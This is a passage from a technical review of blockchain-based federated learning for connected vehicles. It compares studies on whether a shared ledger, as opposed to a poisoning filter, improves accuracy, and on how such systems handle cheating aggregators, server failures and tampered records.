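In the follow-up study, the failure rate with 30% malicious vehicles was at least 5% lower than in two other blockchain systems. But "failure" means something different in each system: vehicles not receiving a message in the relay system, inaccurate traffic predictions in another, and the addition of inaccurate blocks in the third. Because the rates measure different things, comparing them can't establish which system is more secure.

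## Do other studies separate the ledger's effect from the filter's?

Ayaz and colleagues tested a ledger with and without a filter, but never ran the filter on an ordinary server. A complete experiment would use the same vehicles, data and attacks to compare four systems: plain averaging on a server, a filter on a server, plain averaging on a ledger, and the same filter on a ledger. Researchers would then repeat all four tests with an aggregator that cheats.

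The earlier example, in which nine vehicles send +1 and a tenth sends −19, shows what to expect. The filter takes the median of the updates, and the cheating aggregator ignores them and announces −5.

| Version | Result with an honest aggregator | Result with a cheating aggregator |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, server | −1 | −5 |
| Median, server | 1 | −5 |
| Median, ledger | 1 | 1 |
| Plain averaging, ledger | −1 | −1 |

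The ledger results in the last column assume that enough of the ledger's members are honest and have the updates, so they can redo the calculation and reject −5.

If the aggregator is honest, the filter changes the result from −1 to 1 and the ledger has no effect. If the aggregator cheats, the vehicles need both to get the right answer. The aggregator can ignore a filter on its own server, and a ledger without a filter doesn't help much because it enforces the average of the poisoned updates.

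In a real experiment, the researchers would measure accuracy. Let $A_P$ be the accuracy of plain averaging on a server, $A_F$ that of the filter on a server, $A_L$ that of plain averaging on a ledger, and $A_{FL}$ that of the filter on a ledger. Then

$$A_{FL}-A_P=(A_F-A_P)+(A_{FL}-A_F).$$

The first bracket is the filter's effect, and the second is the effect of adding the ledger to the filter. The ledger's effect without a filter is $A_L-A_P$. A study that compares a complete blockchain system with plain averaging measures only the left-hand side.

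The second bracket should be zero when the aggregator is honest and the updates are identical, because the arithmetic is the same. It could be nonzero if the ledger delivers more updates, delays them, or holds deposits that discourage cheating. A fair test would therefore compare the ledger and server versions after equal time as well as equal numbers of rounds. If a committee of vehicles checks the updates in the ledger version, a fair test would use the same committee in the server version.

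### A trust score on a two-level ledger

*DAG-CTFL* (Liao and Chen, 2026) uses a two-level ledger. Roadside units maintain the local level, where each new entry points back to two earlier ones instead of waiting for a block. These links form a directed acyclic graph (DAG). Base stations maintain the global level and vote on each new global model.

The filter uses a trust score for each vehicle, starting at 0.6. A roadside unit updates the score using the vehicle's signatures, the truth of its traffic messages, the quality of its model updates and reports from its neighbours. The unit ignores vehicles that score below 0.5 and weights the others in proportion to their scores.

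This threshold is demanding. The part of the score based on direct observation is

$$e^{-2.2\,e^{-1.3F}},$$

where $F$ is 1 for a perfect record, so even a perfect vehicle gets only 0.55. Direct observation counts for 70% of the total and neighbours' reports for 30%, so this vehicle needs an average of at least 0.39 from its neighbours to stay above 0.5. A car on an empty road may have nobody to vouch for it. Liao and Chen suggest giving direct observation more weight on quiet highways, which would put a perfect vehicle just above the threshold.

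The simulation had 20 vehicles with unevenly divided data, and ten took part in each of 50 rounds. Malicious vehicles added strong noise to their updates, flipped labels or sent empty updates, as a simple free-rider would. The table shows accuracy on handwritten digits. DAG-FL is an older system that also combines a DAG ledger with protection against poisoning.

| Malicious vehicles | Plain averaging | DAG-FL | DAG-CTFL |
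|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 97.8% | 97.9% |
| 5% | 68.4% | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| 10% | 42.3% | 87.0% | 87.1% |
| 15% | 27.7% | 86.4% | 86.7% |
| 20% | 18.4% | 81.8% | 82.4% |

With 15% malicious vehicles, DAG-CTFL scores 59 points higher than plain averaging. That figure is $A_{FL}-A_P$, so it doesn't separate the trust score's effect from the ledger's. Comparing DAG-CTFL with DAG-FL doesn't separate them either, because both systems have a ledger and a filter. Their results differ by at most 0.6 points, less than the standard deviation of either.

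The losses are also oddly uneven. DAG-CTFL's accuracy falls ten points with one attacker among 20 vehicles (5%), but only one more point when two more attackers are added. If the filter had excluded the single attacker early, accuracy should have recovered to nearly 98%. Liao and Chen don't explain the drop. Wrongly excluded honest vehicles are an unlikely cause, since the reported false alarm rate is below 1.8%.

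On the harder CIFAR-10 images, the study's better model scored 70.8% without an attack and 63.4% with 15% malicious vehicles. The study gives no matching figures for plain averaging under attack.

The study varies the settings of the trust score but never removes the ledger. The roadside unit calculates the scores itself and uses the ledger to store them between rounds. For this simulation, an ordinary server could have stored the same 20 scores in a table.

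The system sends 5.8% more data than plain averaging. Checking one signature takes 0.44 milliseconds, and checking a batch of 500 takes 192 milliseconds. These timings don't include the time the ledger needs to confirm an entry.

### Six rival methods, one with a blockchain

Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Parallel Federated Learning With Sharded Blockchain*, tested a wider range of alternatives. Their system trains several models at once. A main chain assigns base stations to each task, and each task has its own smaller chain, called a shard.

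Twenty vehicles trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 or German traffic signs, with the data divided unevenly. The filter works as follows:

1. Each vehicle adds privacy noise to its model and sends it with the number of training examples and the model's error on them.
2. A committee of ten vehicles tests every model on its own data.
3. A base station called the agent compares the committee's errors with the error that the vehicle reported. If the gap is far from the typical gap, the model's validation score $D_i$ is zero.
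4. The agent also compares the vehicle's reported error with those of the other vehicles. If it is far from the median, the training score $T_i$ is zero.
5. The agent averages the models, giving vehicle $i$ the weight

$$q_i=\frac{n_i\,T_i\,D_i}{\sum_k n_k\,T_k\,D_k}.$$

A zero in either score removes the vehicle from the average. But a vehicle that passes both tests can still exaggerate $n_i$.

The system stayed close to its normal accuracy even when 45% of vehicles were malicious and added random noise to their models. It also remained accurate when malicious committee members misreported the errors they had measured. The accuracies under attack appear mostly in charts, so the exact drops are hard to read off.

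The most useful results come from three stronger attacks with 20% malicious participants. Tian and colleagues compared their system with plain averaging and five other defences. They describe only one of these six, Biscotti, as using a blockchain, and it filters updates with Multi-Krum.

In one attack, malicious participants sent harmful models that lay close together. Biscotti did worst of all, below even plain averaging, because Multi-Krum favours updates with close neighbours. RoHFL, a vehicular method that limits the effect of scaled updates, did fairly well against the other two attacks without a blockchain. One of these used artificially generated training examples, and the other was a backdoor for rare inputs. (The charts for the backdoor show the model's accuracy, not how often the backdoor worked.)

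Biscotti and RoHFL differ in more than the blockchain, so we can't use these results to measure the blockchain's effect. The results do show that an attacker who knows how to beat a filter can still beat it when the system uses a blockchain.

The remaining tests varied the number of vehicles and the size of the committee, and examined the scores for honest and malicious models. None of them ran the filter without the ledger. A timing test compared the full system with plain averaging, using 30 nodes:

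| Data | Accuracy reached | Plain averaging | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97% | 372 s | 1,767 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.8% | 14,034 s | 24,914 s |
| Traffic signs | 83.9% | 2,330 s | 4,100 s |

The full system took between 1.8 and 4.7 times as long. Some of the extra time went to the committee's testing, which a server version would also need, and some to the ledger. The whole experiment ran on one computer, where uploading to the ledger and downloading the global model took 4.1 to 7.4 seconds, depending on the data. If that is the time per round, as it probably is, it would use up to 37% of a 20-second radio contact.

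### A ledger that takes no part in training

The ledger in *FL-BC-IDS* (Alwash, Aljabbari and colleagues, 2026) can't affect accuracy because it plays no part in training, combining or using the models. Vehicles train sets of decision trees to detect cyberattacks, roadside units combine the trees, and a final stage averages the units' predictions. The system then publishes hashes of the records, along with the results of checking some zero-knowledge proofs, on a test network for the Ethereum blockchain.

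The main test used four vehicles and two roadside units. The table shows F1 scores averaged over ten runs, for attacks on network traffic and on a car's internal network.

| Version | Network traffic | Inside the car |
|---|---|---|
| Central training | 99.69% | 99.996% |
| Federated, without privacy noise | 99.47% | 99.995% |
| Full system | 98.36% | 99.95% |

The 1.1-point loss on network traffic comes from the noise that protects the training data, because the researchers switched off that noise for the comparison. The scores on messages inside the car are less impressive than they look, since 99.8% of the test messages have an exact copy in the training data.

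The system also has no filter for poisoned updates. A roadside unit checks the signature, the hashes and whether the update belongs to the current round and to that unit, so a correctly signed backdoor would pass. Alwash and colleagues say that their system doesn't detect poisoning, and no vehicle in their training runs sent a poisoned update.

In a harder test, 20 vehicles had very uneven data and 18 of 160 planned contributions never arrived. The F1 score was 98.5%. The roadside units also rejected one update signed for an earlier round and one signed for a different unit, but a server could make these checks too.

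Preparing the evidence takes noticeable time. Commitments and proofs took 22 of 277 seconds on the network-traffic task and 24 of 61 seconds on the smaller in-car task. Publishing a proof took 13.7 seconds on average, and the entry took another 18 minutes to become final. Publication happens after training, so this wait doesn't delay the model.

### Two studies from 2022

*Privacy-preserving Federated Learning Cyber-threat Detection*, an older vehicular study by Moulahi, Jabbar and colleagues, shows how easily readers can mistake another effect for the ledger's. The study divided the VeReMi data on false and abusive safety messages evenly among five vehicles. Each vehicle trained four kinds of classifier, and a smart contract combined the results.

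They report that accuracy and precision fell by 7.1% on average, but their figures for the four classifiers give average losses of 7.8 percentage points in accuracy and 7.2 in precision. The best classifier's accuracy fell from 88.4% to 82.5%.

The higher figures came from another team's classifiers, trained on all the data in one place. The loss therefore reflects the change from central to federated training, and perhaps differences between the two teams' methods, but doesn't measure the blockchain's effect. The cyberattacks in this study are examples for the classifiers to recognise, and none of the five vehicles poisoned its update. Moulahi and colleagues suggest excluding vehicles whose results are far from the average, but didn't test this. Combining the models took under 0.2 seconds for the fastest classifier, on a blockchain simulated on one laptop-class machine.

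Lee and Kim (2022), in *DAG-Based Blockchain Sharding for Secure Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, came closer to separating the two effects, though their system wasn't designed for vehicles. Fifty participants learned to read handwritten digits, and each had pictures of only two of the ten digits. They formed five groups, each with its own small ledger. When adding a model, a participant merged it with two earlier ones, chosen by three criteria:

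- accuracy on the participant's own data
- similarity to the participant's own model
- how rarely the same participants appear in the model's history, which limits the influence of any one of them

Each group then sent one model to a main blockchain, and participants voted on whether to use it or keep the group's previous model.

With half of the participants adding noise to their models, the full system reached 85.2%. Lee and Kim then removed or changed parts of the filter while keeping the ledger:

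| What they changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.2% |
| No check for repeated participants | 76.8% |
| No check for repeated participants or similarity | Training failed |
| One vote on all five group models together | 77.3% |
| No vote | Serious damage, shown only in a chart |

This is good evidence that the ledger alone couldn't protect the model. But each version still had some of the other checks, so it isn't a full test of a ledger without a filter. It also leaves open whether the checks would work equally well on a server, although nothing in them seems to require a blockchain, since a server could keep the history of merged models and collect the votes.

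The comparison with ordinary filters is less fair. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all failed when half of the participants were malicious, but all three need an honest majority. They also did badly without an attack, at 62.4%, 65.8% and 55.4%, because the participants' data differed so much. Without an attack, plain averaging reached about 79% and Lee and Kim's system reached 85.7%, so some of their system's advantage doesn't come from protection against attackers.

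Under label swapping, the gap between the full system and plain averaging was larger. With half of the participants malicious, the full system reached 77.2% and plain averaging reached 9.8%. Like the 59-point gap for DAG-CTFL, this gap measures the effect of the whole system rather than the ledger or the filter alone.

### Which versions did they test?

The next table compares these five studies with the relay experiment by Ayaz and colleagues and the token-based voting system of Dong and colleagues. "Same filter" means the filter used in the complete system.

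| Study | Plain averaging, server | Same filter, server | Same filter, ledger | Ledger, no poisoning filter | Cheating aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and Chen | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Tian and colleagues | Yes | No, only other filters | Yes | No | Argued, not tested |
| Alwash and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes, but no poisoning | Altered records only |
| Moulahi and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes, but no poisoning | No |
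| Lee and Kim | Yes | No, only other filters | Yes | Partly | Group leaders only |
| Ayaz and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dong and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

None of the seven studies ran its filter on an ordinary server, so none measured $A_{FL}-A_F$, the ledger's contribution to a filtered system. For most, this would have been a small addition. Tian and colleagues, for example, could have kept the same committee and scores and had one server calculate the average.

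The results fit the expectation that a ledger adds no accuracy when the aggregator is honest. Accuracy fell when Lee and Kim weakened the filter and kept the ledger, and Biscotti's blockchain didn't make up for its filter's weaknesses. But a study could find that deposits or better delivery of updates affect accuracy.

### If the aggregator cheats

The case for a ledger is strongest when the aggregator itself might cheat, as in the last column of the first table, where it announces −5. If three carmakers train a model together and one of them runs the only server, that company could leave out its rivals' updates or favour the conditions in which its own cars drive.

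Tian and colleagues address this by having base stations check one another's calculations. The stations take turns as agent, and the agent must record the committee's errors, the new global model and hashes of the vehicles' models. The stations pass the vehicles' models to one another beforehand, so the others can repeat the agent's calculation. If most of them get a different result, they reject the block and ban the agent.

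They support this design only with an argument, since the experiments have no cheating agent. The argument also has a gap, because the agent chooses the committee, supposedly at random, and could choose accomplices who give a poisoned model good ratings. The other base stations would then repeat the calculation with the accomplices' figures and get the same result. Using the hash of an earlier block to pick the committee, as *PoCQ* does to assign validators, would make this harder.

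Lee and Kim's voting test comes closest to an experiment with cheating aggregators. Each group's leader sends the main blockchain a model that combines several participants' work. In the test, malicious leaders sent poisoned models, which seriously damaged the global model when there was no vote. With the vote, the system reached 85.2%. But the vote provided the protection, and the node that combined the five group models was always honest.

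Alwash and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect a false result afterwards. The auditor combines the saved updates again in their recorded order and compares the hash of the result with the recorded hash. This exposed an altered combined model and a change in the order of the updates. However, the researchers don't claim that their system resists malicious aggregators. The roadside unit decides which vehicles to admit, and the reason it must record for each exclusion could be unfair. An audit after training also comes too late for cars that have already used a bad model.

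To prevent that, cars could refuse each new global model until the ledger has confirmed it. On the public test network that Alwash and colleagues used, this would add about 18 minutes to every round, or 15 hours over 50 rounds. A permissioned ledger can be much faster, but it needs enough independent members. Liao and Chen's global level uses one of the usual consensus protocols, so their simulation, with only three base stations, could not tolerate even one dishonest station. They also assume that roadside units follow the rules, even though these units read the updates, calculate the trust scores and do the first stage of averaging.

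### If a server fails

None of the five studies switched off an aggregator during training to see whether the others could continue. Alwash and colleagues tested missing vehicles, which is a different problem because a server can average the updates that do arrive.

Having several base stations helps only if the system can continue without one of them. Tian and colleagues are inconsistent about whether theirs can. They write that a new block needs the approval of most members, but in their algorithm the agent waits until every member has signed.

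The difference is large. Suppose each machine is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others, and another base station takes over if the agent fails.

| Arrangement | Share of rounds that stop |
|---|---|
| One server | 1% |
| Five base stations, all must sign | 4.9% |
| Five base stations, any three must sign | 0.001% |
| One server with a standby | 0.01% |

If every base station must sign, the ledger is less reliable than a single server. It is far more reliable if only a majority must sign, but a standby server already prevents most of the failures. The ledger has a clearer advantage when the operator might go bankrupt or leave the project, since a standby owned by the same company may disappear too.

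### If the operators disagree about what happened

Suppose one carmaker accuses another of sending a poisoned update, and the accused company says the server operator altered it. A signature would show what the company sent, and a hash on a shared ledger would show what the operator recorded.

In tests by Alwash and colleagues, the checks rejected a corrupted signature and a privacy record that didn't match the update, and an auditor detected a record that someone had changed afterwards. In a subtler deception, a vehicle signed a report that paired its model with predictions from a different one. The signature was valid, but the auditor rebuilt the model, compared its predictions with the reported ones and rejected the report. All five proofs from the main run passed when the researchers published them.

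These are small, deliberate tests by the system's own designers, but they show the records can expose several kinds of tampering. The evidence still depends on someone keeping the files, and even a complete record may not settle the accusation, because none of these checks can detect whether a signed update is poisoned.

Nearly all of this checking happens outside the blockchain, on ordinary files, so the signed log described earlier could support most of the same audits. To show what a ledger adds, an experiment would need several operators with different data, one of which drops its rivals' updates or announces a false model. The researchers could then run it with a ledger and with a signed log, and count the rounds before the other operators detect the cheating and the cars that receive a bad model in the meantime.
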